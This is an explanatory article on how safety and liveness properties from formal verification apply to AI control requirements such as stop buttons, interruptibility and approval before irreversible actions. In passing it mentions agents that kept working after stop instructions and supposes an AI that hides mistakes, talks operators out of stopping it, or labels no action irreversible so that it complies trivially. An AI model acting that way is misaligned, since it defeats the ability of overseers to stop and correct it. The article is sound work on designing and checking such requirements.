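# Safety and liveness in requirements for human control of AI systems

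## Control requirements as statements about runs

Requirements for human control of an AI system are rules about who decides what the system does. They require that people can stop it, override it, or take back a task they have handed over. Legislators, standards bodies and AI developers usually write these rules in ordinary language. Safety and liveness are two classes of requirement that computer scientists have used since 1977 to describe how a program should behave while it runs. Roughly, a safety requirement forbids something from ever happening, and a liveness requirement requires that something eventually happen. The distinction matters for human control because it determines what people can prove from a record of an AI system's behaviour. For example, a log can show that an operator lost control at 14:05 yesterday, but no log by itself, however long, can show that the operator will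 never get control back.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes a typical control requirement, which it calls "interruptibility". It requires that human operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) "at any point", and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. The paper mentions this requirement alongside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

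Almost nothing in these texts concerns a single moment. A stop button that works on Monday morning meets the words "at any point" only if it also works on Monday afternoon and on every occasion after that. To reverse an action is to relate the present to an earlier state of affairs. Bengio and colleagues also list a principle of "runtime assurance", because an agent that keeps information from one session to the next may no longer behave as it did when its developers approved it. A control requirement therefore usually concerns a whole course of events. (The word "can" adds a difficulty of its own, since it is about what humans could do, whether or not they ever do it.)

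### States, runs and prefixes

A state describes everything relevant at one moment, and whoever builds the model chooses what is relevant. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) represent a program's execution as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. Such a sequence is called a run, and a finite beginning of a run is called a prefix. An observer can only ever see a prefix.

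Infinite sequences suit a system in continuing service, even one that people will eventually shut down, because its run has no agreed last step and what its operators have seen so far could continue in many ways. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on agents built from large language models, instead treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and judges it as a whole. That works for a plan of twelve steps, which fails a requirement to hand back control if the agent has not done so by the end of the twelfth.

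A trace property is the set of runs that comply with some requirement. For example, the requirement "Humans hold authority at every moment" corresponds to the set of runs in which humans always hold authority. A system has the property if every run it could produce is in the set, so it fails if it could produce even one run outside the set, whether or not that run ever takes place.

### A five-state model

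The following model has five states and is deliberately crude. The letter h stands for the statement "humans hold decision authority over the system now".

| State | Meaning | Possible next states | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, supervised | Humans direct what the system does | S, D, O | true |
| O, off | The system does nothing | O | true |
| D, delegated | The system decides; a human command alone returns it to S | D, S, C | false |
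| C, consent-dependent | The system decides; a return to S needs the AI's agreement | C, S, L | false |
| L, locked out | The system decides; no way back exists | L | false |

For example, the system might be a coding agent. In S, an engineer approves each change before the agent makes it. In D, the engineer lets the agent work through the night and can revoke the permission at will. In C, the agent administers the accounts that the engineer would need to revoke the permission, so the engineer has to ask the agent. A run that reaches C can still go well, or it can end in L. Runs start in S unless an example starts elsewhere. The model leaves out restarts, so a system that is turned off stays off.

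Because h is about holding authority now, it is false during the night in D, when the agent decides, even though the engineer could regain authority with one command. Under this convention, h is also false in C and L. It does not distinguish a night's delegation from a permanent lockout, because the two differ only in the moves that remain open.

A variant drops the state L and the move from C to L, so that C leads only to C or back to S. Nobody gets locked out in this variant, but the run S D C C C … is still possible. In that run, the AI could always still agree but never does.

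In the full model, humans hold authority throughout the run S S S … but not throughout the run S D S S …, so the model lacks the property "humans hold authority at every moment", however cautious its operators are in practice.

### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport's example of safety is partial correctness, which means that if a program starts with correct input and stops, it has produced the correct output. His example of liveness is termination, which means that the program stops. Both are needed because a program that loops forever is partially correct but useless.

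Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, explained where the ideas of safety and liveness came from. Earlier work had proved partial correctness and termination for single programs, but few multiprocess algorithms were meant to terminate, so both ideas had to become more general. Partial correctness was generalized to safety, which is what a program is allowed to do, and termination to liveness, which is what it must eventually do. AI services that run without a planned end are in much the same position as those algorithms.

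Traffic lights at a road junction illustrate both kinds of property. "The lights never show green in both directions" is a safety property. One photograph of green lights in both directions refutes it, whatever happens afterwards. "A waiting driver eventually gets a green light" is a liveness property. Even an hour's wait does not refute it, because the light may still change.

Alpern and Schneider turned this into definitions. Let Fin be the set of all finite sequences of states and Inf the set of all infinite ones. For a run σ, write σᵢ for its first i states, and write αβ for the run that begins with the finite sequence α and goes on with β. A trace property P is a safety property if

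∀σ ∈ Inf: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ Inf: σᵢβ ∉ P.

In words, every run that violates P has a prefix that no continuation can repair. Such a prefix is a bad prefix. P is a liveness property if

∀α ∈ Fin: ∃β ∈ Inf: αβ ∈ P.

If P is a liveness property, every prefix has some continuation that satisfies P, so P has no bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider linked this idea to Cicero's line "While there's life there's hope." The set of all runs, which requires nothing, is the only trace property that is both a safety property and a liveness property.

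A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point in a run, but the "good thing" that a liveness property requires need not happen at any one point. It may consist of infinitely many events, as when a process has to make progress again and again. Alpern and Schneider also argued that no broader definition of liveness could be right. If no continuation of some prefix could satisfy the property, that prefix would itself be a "bad thing" that the property forbids, and the property would be partly a safety property.

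A narrower definition, "absolute liveness", requires that any run satisfying the property still satisfy it when placed after any prefix. The requirement that every request to stop is eventually followed by a stop fails this test, although it plainly requires something to happen. A run with no requests and no stops satisfies the requirement, but placing that run after a prefix with one unanswered request leaves the request unanswered forever. Alpern and Schneider rejected the narrower definition for this reason. Control requirements often have the form "whenever humans ask, the system eventually complies", so the broad definition is the right one here.

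The continuations β range over all infinite sequences of states, including sequences that the system could never produce. In the five-state model nothing leads out of L, but S D C L S S S … is still a sequence of states, so it counts in deciding whether a requirement is a liveness property. The classification therefore depends only on the requirement. Determining what a particular system can still do after reaching L requires a model of that system.

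*Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) tests a prefix by repeating its last state forever and checking whether the resulting run satisfies the property. If a run violates a safety property, this test identifies the shortest violating prefix, whose last step broke the rule (or whose only state did, if the run was wrong from the start). Lamport restricts the method to properties whose truth does not change when states are repeated, which excludes requirements that count steps, such as "authority returns within three steps". Suppose a run starts in D. Repeating D forever breaks this requirement, but the run D S S … meets it, so a prefix can fail Lamport's test and still have a continuation that meets the requirement. The requirement is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because once D is followed by three states without authority, no continuation can meet the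 deadline.

### Always, eventually, until

Requirements are easier to check when written as formulas than as sentences. According to Lamport's retrospective, Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977, and Dantas and colleagues find that it dominates the literature on specifying what language-model agents should do. Four of its operators are enough for most control requirements: G (always), F (eventually), U (until) and W (until, or forever if the awaited condition never holds). In the formulas below, S means "the system is in state S" and O means "the system is in state O".

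| Formula | Meaning | A run that satisfies it | A run that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G h | Humans hold authority at every moment | S S O O … | S D S S … |
| F O | Humans eventually switch the system off | S D S O O … | S S S S … |
| S U O | Humans supervise the system until they switch it off, and they do switch it off | S S O O … | S S S S … |
| S W O | Humans supervise the system until they switch it off, or forever | S S S S … | S D S O O … |

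The formula G h is a safety property, because once a run reaches a state without authority, no continuation can satisfy the formula. F O is a liveness property, because any prefix can still be continued to O. S W O and S U O differ only on the run that stays in S forever. S W O permits that run and is a safety property, because a run can violate it only by leaving S for a state other than O, and the violation is certain at that step. S U O forbids the run that stays in S, but every prefix of that run could still continue to O, so S U O is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because no continuation of a prefix such as S D can satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every such property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

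A requirement that uses a word like "before" can leave unclear whether U or W is meant. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) drew up 30 temporal-logic properties for systems in which a host agent distributes work among other agents and tools, and sorted them into liveness, safety, completeness and fairness. Their example of safety is an automated financial planner in which the agent that makes transactions will not invest before the planning agent has calculated the risk. In the notation above, that is (no investment) W (risk calculated). With U in place of W, the formula would also require the planning agent to calculate the risk eventually, even for a customer who has left. Their example of liveness is that every request from a user eventually gets a response, or G (request → F response), where the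 arrow means "if … then".

Translating the sentence into the right formula is the weak point. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from natural language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Stronger models may well do better, but if a rule can be read in two ways, better translation skills won't show which reading its author intended.

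### World models, and the word "safety"

"Guaranteed safe" AI, a family of approaches that researchers proposed in 2024, also uses a system model and a requirement, along with a verifier. The system model, called the world model, is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The requirement, called the safety specification, is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

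The five-state model is a toy world model in this sense, and G h could be a specification for it. Any proof is relative to the model, so if the real system can lock people out, an operator can learn nothing about lockout from a proof about the variant without L. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind through a £59m programme. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value under mathematical safety guarantees. Its current aim, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is for fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems.

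A "safety specification" in the guaranteed-safe sense may well contain liveness properties. Dantas and colleagues use the term "safety property" even more loosely, for any temporal formula about an agent's actions and states, so F O would count as one. Safety in Alpern and Schneider's sense is unrelated to harmlessness. "Humans never hold authority", G ¬h (where ¬ means "not"), is a safety property because a single moment of human authority refutes it. Most people would feel much safer with "Humans eventually regain authority", but it is not a safety property.

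## How a control requirement splits into a safety part and a liveness part

A rule about stopping an AI system usually forbids one thing and requires another. For example, a contract might state that after a stop request the AI starts no new action until it is off, and that it eventually turns off. Like the formula S U O, the rule as a whole is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a run complies with the rule exactly when it complies with both parts.

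### The stop rule as two formulas

Three letters describe the current state in this example: r stands for "someone issues a stop request", a for "the AI starts a new action" and o for "the AI is off". The rule is

G(r → (¬a U o)).

A set of lecture slides by Tripakis (2019), *Formal Specification*, gives an identity that splits "until" in two: p U q = (F q) ∧ (p W q). Applying it to every stop request gives

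G(r → (¬a U o)) = G(r → (¬a W o)) ∧ G(r → F o).

The no-new-action rule is G(r → (¬a W o)). A request is open from the moment someone issues it until the AI is off, and a run breaks the rule only if a new action starts while a request is open. Nothing that happens later can undo that, so the rule is a safety property. The switch-off rule, G(r → F o), is a liveness property because after any prefix of a run, the AI could still switch off and stay off. An AI that receives a request, finishes its current task, and then stays idle but switched on forever obeys the no-new-action rule but breaks the switch-off rule.

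The identity applies only to formulas that contain "until". The theorem covers every set of runs, including sets that no formula describes, so its proof needs a more general construction.

### Closed and dense sets

Alpern and Schneider based their proof on computer scientist Gordon Plotkin's proposal to describe safety properties as closed sets and liveness properties as dense sets. These terms come from topology, and whether a set is closed or dense depends on which runs count as close together. Here, two runs are close if they share a long prefix.

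A set of runs is closed if it contains every run that its members come arbitrarily close to. The set of runs that obey the stop rule is not closed. For example, the runs r o o …, r – o o …, r – – o o … and so on, where a dash is a state in which r, a and o are all false, all obey the rule, although the AI takes a little longer to turn off each time. These runs come arbitrarily close to r – – – …, because they share longer and longer prefixes with it. But r – – – … is not in the set, because the AI never turns off in that run, which breaks the rule.

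This cannot happen with a safety property. Every violating run has a bad prefix that no compliant run shares, so compliant runs cannot come arbitrarily close to it.

A dense set of runs has members arbitrarily close to every run. On the number line, for example, the numbers with finitely many decimal places are dense. 1/3 is not one of them, but 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on get arbitrarily close to it. For runs, "dense" means that every prefix is the beginning of some run in the set, which is the definition of liveness.

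The closure of a property P, written cl(P), is the set of runs σ such that every prefix of σ has a continuation in P. It contains every run in P.

The closure of the stop rule is exactly the no-new-action rule, G(r → (¬a W o)). If a run obeys the no-new-action rule, we can cut it off at any point and keep the AI off from then on. Any request open at the cut then ends with the AI off and no new action in between, so the new run obeys the whole stop rule. Every prefix of the original run therefore has a compliant continuation. A run that breaks the no-new-action rule has a prefix with no compliant continuation, so it is not in the closure.

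### The proof

Let P be any trace property.

1. P is contained in cl(P). If σ is in P, then every prefix of σ has a continuation in P, namely σ itself.
2. cl(P) is a safety property. If σ is not in cl(P), some prefix σᵢ has no continuation in P. Every other run that begins with σᵢ has the same hopeless prefix, so it is not in cl(P) either. This makes σᵢ a bad prefix.
3. cl(P) is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let Q be any safety property that contains P. If σ is not in Q, some prefix of σ has no continuation in Q, and so none in P, which means that σ is not in cl(P). Hence cl(P) is contained in Q.
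4. Let L be the set of all runs except those that are in cl(P) but not in P. In symbols, L = ¬(cl(P) − P), which is the same as P ∪ ¬cl(P). The runs that are in both cl(P) and L are exactly the runs in P, so cl(P) ∩ L = P.
5. L is a liveness property. Take any prefix α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If α has no continuation in P, then no run that begins with α is in cl(P), so all of them are in L. Either way, α has a continuation in L.

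Alpern and Schneider proved by contradiction that L is dense. If it were not, every continuation of some prefix would be in cl(P) but not in P. Removing those continuations from cl(P) would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, but cl(P) is the smallest safety property containing P.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove the theorem differently in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. They start from prefixes that settle whether a property holds, whatever comes next, and recover the topology from those. They also checked all their proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step.

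### A requirement can have several liveness parts

For the stop rule, the liveness part L that the proof builds is not the switch-off rule. It is

G(r → (¬a U o)) ∨ ¬G(r → (¬a W o)),

or in words, "the run obeys the whole stop rule, or it breaks the no-new-action rule". The table compares the two liveness parts on four runs.

| Run | Whole stop rule | No-new-action rule | Switch-off rule | Liveness part from the proof |
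|---|---|---|---|---|
| r – o o … | obeys | obeys | obeys | obeys |
| r – – – … | breaks | obeys | breaks | breaks |
| r a o o … | breaks | breaks | obeys | obeys |
| r a a a … | breaks | breaks | breaks | obeys |

In the last run, the AI ignores the stop request and keeps starting new actions forever. The run still satisfies the liveness part from the proof, because every run that has already broken the safety part does. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) calls these extra runs "excess junk", which is included to make the liveness part a liveness property and which the safety property then rules out.

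The proof builds the most permissive liveness part, L. Suppose L′ is another property with cl(P) ∩ L′ = P. Any run in L′ is either in cl(P), in which case it must be in P, or outside cl(P). In both cases it is in L, so L′ is contained in L.

Someone who writes rules for an AI system will usually want a stricter liveness part than the one from the proof. With that one, an AI could permanently satisfy the liveness clause by starting a single forbidden action, and it would never have to switch off. Under the switch-off rule, it still has to switch off after the breach. The choice also matters to anyone who tests the two clauses separately, which *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) notes sometimes causes problems. The choice doesn't affect a proof that a system obeys the whole stop rule, because all liveness parts agree on the runs that obey the no-new-action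 rule.

### When the two parts interfere

In practice, people often write the two parts directly instead of deriving them from a single requirement. Lamport's specification language TLA, for example, describes an algorithm by its initial states, its permitted steps and a liveness formula. The permitted steps can take hundreds of lines to describe, while the liveness formula takes at most a few.

Safety and liveness parts can conflict when people write them separately. An answer in *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a thread on a forum for TLA users, gives a small example. The safety part requires x to start at 1 or 2 and to double with every change, and the liveness part requires x to eventually equal 17. Each part is satisfiable, but no run satisfies both.

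A safety part and a liveness part form a "machine closed" pair if every prefix that the safety part permits has a continuation that satisfies both parts. In other words, the liveness part is live relative to the safety part. The proof always builds a machine closed pair, and the pair for the stop rule is also machine closed, because in both cases the safety part is the closure of the whole requirement.

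Control rules can easily fail this test. Suppose we combine the switch-off rule with a rule that an AI must never switch off after entering "critical mode". If someone issues a stop request once the AI is in critical mode, no continuation can satisfy both rules. Together, the rules forbid people from asking an AI in critical mode to stop, although neither rule contains that restriction.

Dederichs and Weber argued in 1990 that specifications should avoid pairs in which the liveness part rules out finite behaviour that the safety part permits, and they criticized Alpern and Schneider's definitions for allowing this. In *Preserving Liveness* (1991), Abadi, Alpern and colleagues agreed that most reasonable specifications are machine closed, meaning that any finite behaviour the safety part permits can be extended to satisfy both parts. However, they thought it neither desirable nor possible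 to avoid the others, because some specifications are simpler when they are not machine closed, and others arise in the middle of a proof that a detailed design implements a more abstract one. They thought the difficulty came from liveness itself and that a different definition would not remove it. Besides labelling the clauses "safety" and "liveness", someone drafting control rules therefore has to check that both can still be satisfied after any finite behaviour the safety clause permits.

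### Splitting a requirement automatically

The theorem is about sets of runs and does not guarantee that the two parts can be written in the same notation as the original requirement. Alpern and Schneider showed that they can be if the notation can express complements, intersections and closures. Their *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1987) gives a method for splitting requirements written as Büchi automata.

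A Büchi automaton is a finite diagram of nodes and moves that reads a run one state at a time. Some nodes are "accepting", and the automaton accepts a run if the run visits accepting nodes infinitely often. The automaton for the stop rule needs two nodes, Clear (no request is open) and Open (a request is open). It starts at Clear, which is the only accepting node.

| Current node | The AI is off | Not off, no new action | Not off, new action |
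|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Open if there is a request, otherwise Clear | No move if there is a request, otherwise Clear |
| Open | Clear | Open | No move |

If the automaton has no move, it rejects the run. It also rejects the run if a request stays open forever, because the automaton then remains in Open and never returns to an accepting node.

To get the safety part, we first delete any node from which the automaton can no longer accept anything (there are none here), then make all the remaining nodes accepting. The automaton now accepts runs that stay in Open forever but still rejects those in which a new action starts while a request is open, so it expresses the no-new-action rule.

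The liveness part comes from adding an accepting node, Broken, to the original automaton. Every missing move leads to Broken, and the automaton never leaves it. The new automaton accepts the runs that obey the stop rule and those that have broken the no-new-action rule, so it describes the same liveness part as the proof of the theorem. Automata that allow several moves on the same input need a more elaborate construction, because a run may get stuck along one path and succeed along another.

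The same method classifies requirements. Once the useless nodes are gone, all remaining nodes are made accepting. If this does not change which runs the automaton accepts, the requirement is a safety property. If the automaton then accepts every run, the requirement is a liveness property. The stop rule fails the safety test on r – – – … and the liveness test on r a a a ….

### Why the two parts need different proofs

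Alpern and Schneider said the distinction between safety and liveness is useful in practice because people prove the two in different ways. A proof of safety uses an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the system can reach, while a proof of liveness uses a measure that keeps falling but cannot fall forever.

Suppose a coding agent starts every new action through a dispatcher. A stop request closes the dispatcher at once, and the dispatcher stays closed until the agent is off. Jobs already running finish one by one, and the agent turns off when none are left.

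Proving the no-new-action rule requires a record of whether a request is open, because a single state may not show that someone issued a request an hour ago. This record is an extra variable, and Lamport notes that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. With the record, the rule becomes "no action starts while a request is open".

This statement is true of the agent, but induction cannot prove it on its own. In a state where a request and the dispatcher are both open and no action is starting, the statement is true, but an action could start at the next step. The agent never reaches such a state, so the proof needs a statement that excludes it: "while a request is open, the dispatcher is closed". This second statement holds at the start, when there are no requests. Every step preserves it, because a new request closes the dispatcher and no step reopens it until the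 agent is off. In Lamport's terms, it is an "inductive invariant", meaning that any step from a state that satisfies it, even a state the system can never reach, leads to another state that satisfies it.

To prove the switch-off rule, let n be the number of running jobs, and assume that as long as jobs are running, one of them eventually finishes. Each time a job finishes, n falls by one. By the invariant from the safety proof, the dispatcher is closed, so n cannot rise. It therefore eventually reaches zero, and the agent switches off. Without the assumption, a job could hang forever, in which case n could stay at 1 and the agent's run would be r – – – ….

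The measure can be anything with a "well-founded" ordering, not just a single number. Well-founded means that no sequence of values can keep falling forever. Suppose each finished job leaves behind a finite number of cleanup tasks, which leave nothing behind themselves. The measure is then the pair (jobs, cleanup tasks), compared by jobs first, so going from (3, 0) to (2, 1000) counts as a fall. No sequence of such pairs can fall forever, so the agent eventually switches off, although nobody can tell at the time of the request how many steps it will take. A proof like this establishes the switch-off rule, but not any version of it with a deadline.

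An invariant alone would not be enough, because an agent that idles forever can satisfy it at every step. *Abstract Framework for All-Path Reachability Analysis toward Safety and Liveness Verification* (2026) addresses this problem in a method for checking that all executions from one set of states reach another. The method's basic notion of correctness, "partial validity", ignores infinite executions, so it could not rule out an agent that idles forever after a stop request. The paper therefore introduces "total validity", which also covers infinite executions, and gives an exact condition under which a proof of partial validity also proves total validity.

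### How much the theorem says

Alpern and Schneider also proved that, as long as there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. The split into a safety part and a liveness part therefore does not show that every requirement consists of two fundamentally different ingredients.

The proof is short. Pick two different states, x and y. Let Lx be the set of runs that eventually stay in x forever, and Ly the set of runs that eventually stay in y forever. Both are liveness properties, because one can continue any prefix by repeating x or y forever. No run is in both sets. Now add P to each of them. The results, P ∪ Lx and P ∪ Ly, are still liveness properties, because adding runs to a dense set leaves it dense. A run that belongs to both must be in P, since it cannot be in both Lx and Ly. Therefore

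(P ∪ Lx) ∩ (P ∪ Ly) = P.

Even a pure safety property such as G h, "humans hold authority at every moment", can be split into two liveness properties. In the five-state model, where D is the delegated state and L is the locked-out state, these are "humans always hold authority, or the system eventually stays in D forever" and "humans always hold authority, or the system eventually stays in L forever". Nobody would write such clauses in a contract, but together they are equivalent to G h. The prefix S D refutes G h but neither clause on its own, because the system could still satisfy the first by staying in D forever or the second by ending up in L forever. An auditor who checked each clause separately would therefore find no violation in a record that already refutes G h.

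The intersection of safety properties is always a safety property, so intersecting them cannot produce any other kind of property. The intersection of liveness properties, however, need not be a liveness property. For example, "the system eventually stays off forever" and "humans supervise the system again and again forever" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both.

Alpern and Schneider report in a footnote that Plotkin, whose topological description they used in their proof, was unhappy with their definition of liveness for this reason. They kept the definition. They thought it naive to hope for a proof that any definition of liveness is correct, because "good things" has no precise meaning, but they took the simplicity of the topological description as a sign that the distinction between safety and liveness was fundamental.

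The theorem is more informative about the safety part than about the liveness part. However one splits a requirement, the same prefixes refute it, and its closure is the set of runs that begin with none of them. The other part is a liveness property, which implies little more than that no prefix refutes it. *Programming interfaces and basic topology* (2009) remarks that it seems hard to say anything interesting about liveness properties in general, and suggests that it may be easier for simple combinations of "infinitely often" and "eventually always".

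*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) extends both of the 1985 theorems to requirements that give each run a score instead of a verdict of "complies" or "violates". A run's score is the lower of its scores on a safety part and a liveness part. It is also the lower of its scores on two suitably chosen liveness properties, again if there are at least two possible states.

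## Readings of "humans can always intervene" that a finite record can refute

Two engineers could build different systems from the sentence "humans can always intervene". One might ensure that a stop command works at every moment, and the other that the AI never does anything irreversible without approval. At least five readings of the sentence are safety properties, so a finite record can show that a system has violated any of them.

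As before, r means "someone issues a stop request", o "the AI is off" and h "humans hold decision authority over the system now". The new letters are v ("the stop action is available"), b ("the AI carries out an irreversible action"), p ("a human approves that action") and d ("the switch is disabled"). F≤k means "now or within the next k steps". The bad prefixes use k = 2, and a dash marks a state in which r and o are both false.

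| Reading | Formula | Shortest bad prefix | What an observer must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The stop action is available in every state | G v | ¬v | Whether the stop action would work now |
| (b) Every stop request takes effect within k steps | G(r → F≤k o) | r – – | Requests, each step after them, and whether the AI is off |
| (c) No irreversible action comes before approval | ¬b W p | b | Irreversible actions and all earlier approvals |
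| (d) The switch is never disabled | G ¬d | d | The condition of the switch |
| (e) Authority is never absent for more than k steps in a row | G F≤k h | ¬h ¬h ¬h | Who holds authority at each step |

The readings differ in how much of a run an observer must see to refute them. A single state can refute (a) or (d), while refuting (b) or (e) takes k + 1 consecutive states. Refuting (c) takes the whole history, because an observer who joins late and sees an irreversible action cannot tell whether someone approved it earlier.

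### Is the stop action available?

Reading (a) is a claim about each present state, although the word "can" makes it look like a claim about the future. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) calls an action "enabled" in a state if the action could be the next step from there. This depends only on the current state, so Lamport remarks that requiring an action to be always possible "just asserts that the action is always enabled", which is a safety property.

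"Always possible" also has a weaker sense, which Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, calls "always eventually possible". It means that from every reachable state, some sequence of steps leads to a state in which the action is enabled. This is a possibility property, and no single run can show whether it holds.

In the five-state model, suppose the stop action is a human command that works without the AI's consent. It is available in S (supervised) and D (delegated) but not in C (consent-dependent) or L (locked out), and it counts as available in O, where the system is already off. The run S D S S … satisfies (a), although humans do not hold authority while the system is in D. The prefix S D C violates (a), even if the AI would have agreed to every later request. It does not yet violate the weaker sense, because there is still a way back to S from C.

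An observer can see availability only if the state records it. A model can include a variable for it, but many real logs list only events. Two coding agents could have identical logs for a month even if an expired password disabled the stop command on only one of them in the first week. That agent would have violated (a), but its log wouldn't show the violation because nobody had tried the command. Someone who sees only events can refute (a) only by trying to stop the system.

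If a tester tries the stop command and the AI is still running a second later, the command may just be slow, so the tester has to set a time limit and ends up testing (b). A successful trial shows that the stop action was available at that moment, but is little evidence of whether it was available in the hour before or after. Trials also interrupt the work, which is a reason not to run them often. Operators can log availability more directly, for example with a device that tests the connection every minute, but the log then covers only the parts that the device tests.

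### Deadlines, approvals and switches

Reading (b) is a safety property because of its deadline, however long the deadline is. Lamport, in *Liveness*, points out that even "in less than a billion years" makes a requirement a safety property, since the first billion years of a run are enough to refute it. (How to choose k is a separate question.)

Deadlines in seconds need more care than deadlines in steps. Lamport describes "Zeno behaviors", in which a run has infinitely many steps but its clock never passes some fixed time. If the clock advances by half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, a one-second deadline never expires. In such a model, an AI could run forever without missing the deadline. Real clocks don't behave like this, but a carelessly written model can allow it, so a proof that an AI stops in time has to rule it out.

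*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) recorded AI models that kept working after an instruction to stop, which refutes (b) for those systems if the deadline allows no further work.

Reading (c) concerns order, like the earlier rule that an automated financial planner must not invest before calculating the risk. Lamport shows that TLA can express such a rule only with an extra variable that records whether the required event has already happened. Someone checking approvals likewise needs a record of them from the start that the AI cannot edit. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that checks AI agents against written rules while they run, also treats rules of this form as safety properties.

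The formula ¬b W p covers only one irreversible action. If b stood for irreversible actions in general, a single approval would permit every later irreversible action. Each action therefore needs its own copy of the formula.

It also matters when an action counts as done, because asking a person after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) counts an action as done once the software can no longer take it back on its own, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. Khan wrote four safety clauses for the approval, rejection, resumption and cancellation of an agent's actions, and a recorded run is enough to tell whether each was violated. Khan tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks, and none fully met the clauses. In some cases an action went ahead while a person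 was still deciding whether to allow it.

Reading (d) is about a device, while (a) is about what people can do. A working switch behind a locked door satisfies (d) but not (a) if nobody has the key. If a system has two switches and one is broken, (a) still holds but (d) does not. Even an intact switch may not stop everything. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that AI agents can be spread over many services, so stopping one part may leave the activity running elsewhere. However, (d) is easier to check from a log, provided every way of disabling the switch leaves an entry.

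Reading (e) requires authority to return to humans within k steps, whether or not they could have taken it back themselves. With k = 0 it is G h. With k = 2, the run S D D D S S … violates (e), although a single command could have ended the delegation at any point. The run S D C S S … satisfies (e), although in C the humans depended on the AI's consent. The first run satisfies reading (a) and the second violates it. Protecting against both overlong delegation and dependence on the AI therefore requires both clauses.

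### A repaired lapse still counts

Suppose the server that handles stop commands restarts at 03:00 and is unreachable for one second. The run violates (a), even if nobody wanted to stop the AI during that second and the server works perfectly for the next ten years. Alpern and Schneider describe the "bad thing" that a safety property forbids as irremediable, because the property requires that it never happen.

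A rule this strict is useful because an AI agent can do a lot in one second, and restoring the stop command does not undo any of it. A rule that excused repaired lapses would also let an AI disable the stop command whenever convenient, as long as it restored the command afterwards. And because later good behaviour cannot overturn a recorded violation, an auditor who finds one can reach a verdict immediately.

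However, every long-lived system needs maintenance, and (d) makes no exception for engineers who may have to disable a switch to replace it. A one-second outage also makes the formula false, just as a permanent lockout does. The formula then stays false whatever anyone does, so it gives nobody a further reason to repair the switch.

One compromise is G F≤k v, which allows outages of up to k steps. This is still a safety property, and its violations are still irremediable. But short outages can recur forever. With k = 2, the stop action could be missing for two states, available for one, missing for two again, and so on, which makes it unavailable two thirds of the time. Requiring that at most one in any hundred consecutive states lacks a working stop action prevents this. That requirement is also a safety property, because two such states within a hundred consecutive states refute it.

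The strict version suits (c) best, since repairing an approval process will not bring back deleted data. For (a) and (d), it seems more practical to allow short outages but require that the AI take no irreversible action during them, written G(¬v → ¬b). A maintenance outage alone then doesn't violate the requirement, but an irreversible action by the AI during the outage does.

### Compliance by doing nothing

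An AI that is off from the start, stays off and has an intact switch satisfies all five readings. It meets every stop request at once because it is already off, it does nothing irreversible, and humans hold authority throughout. Lamport observes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. His standard example is mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section of their code at the same time, which holds if no process ever enters that section. But an AI that sits idle in L still violates (a) and (e).

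A busy AI can also satisfy (b) without ever stopping, as long as nobody asks it to. The formula only constrains what happens after a request, so it holds in every run without one, even if the AI would have ignored any request. This matters if the AI can influence whether people ask. An agent that hid its mistakes, or persuaded its operator that stopping would have serious drawbacks, might never receive a request. The tests by Biyani and colleagues would not reveal this behaviour, because they all include a stop request.

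Reading (c) has a similar gap. If the AI decides which of its actions count as irreversible, it can comply by labelling none of them that way.

For models, Lamport recommends checking that the interesting event can happen. Someone who has verified mutual exclusion should then use the checking tool to test whether "no process is ever in its critical section" is also true in every reachable state. If it is, the first result means very little. The same check works for (b). If "nobody ever issues a stop request" is true throughout the model, a proof of (b) doesn't show how the AI responds to one. For a deployed system, the closest equivalent is a drill in which someone issues a stop request and times the response.

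Khan's four clauses also need such a check. Khan deliberately leaves out the liveness requirement that someone eventually decides on every waiting action, so a gate that blocked every action forever would satisfy all four. Khan built a gate to enforce the clauses and tested whether agents could still do their work behind it. The agents completed customer-service tasks, and the gate did not refuse any legitimate database change.

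### A stop that nobody uses

Reading (a) requires only that people could stop the system at any time, so it can hold even when something goes wrong and nobody intervenes. Perez gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man died ten days later.

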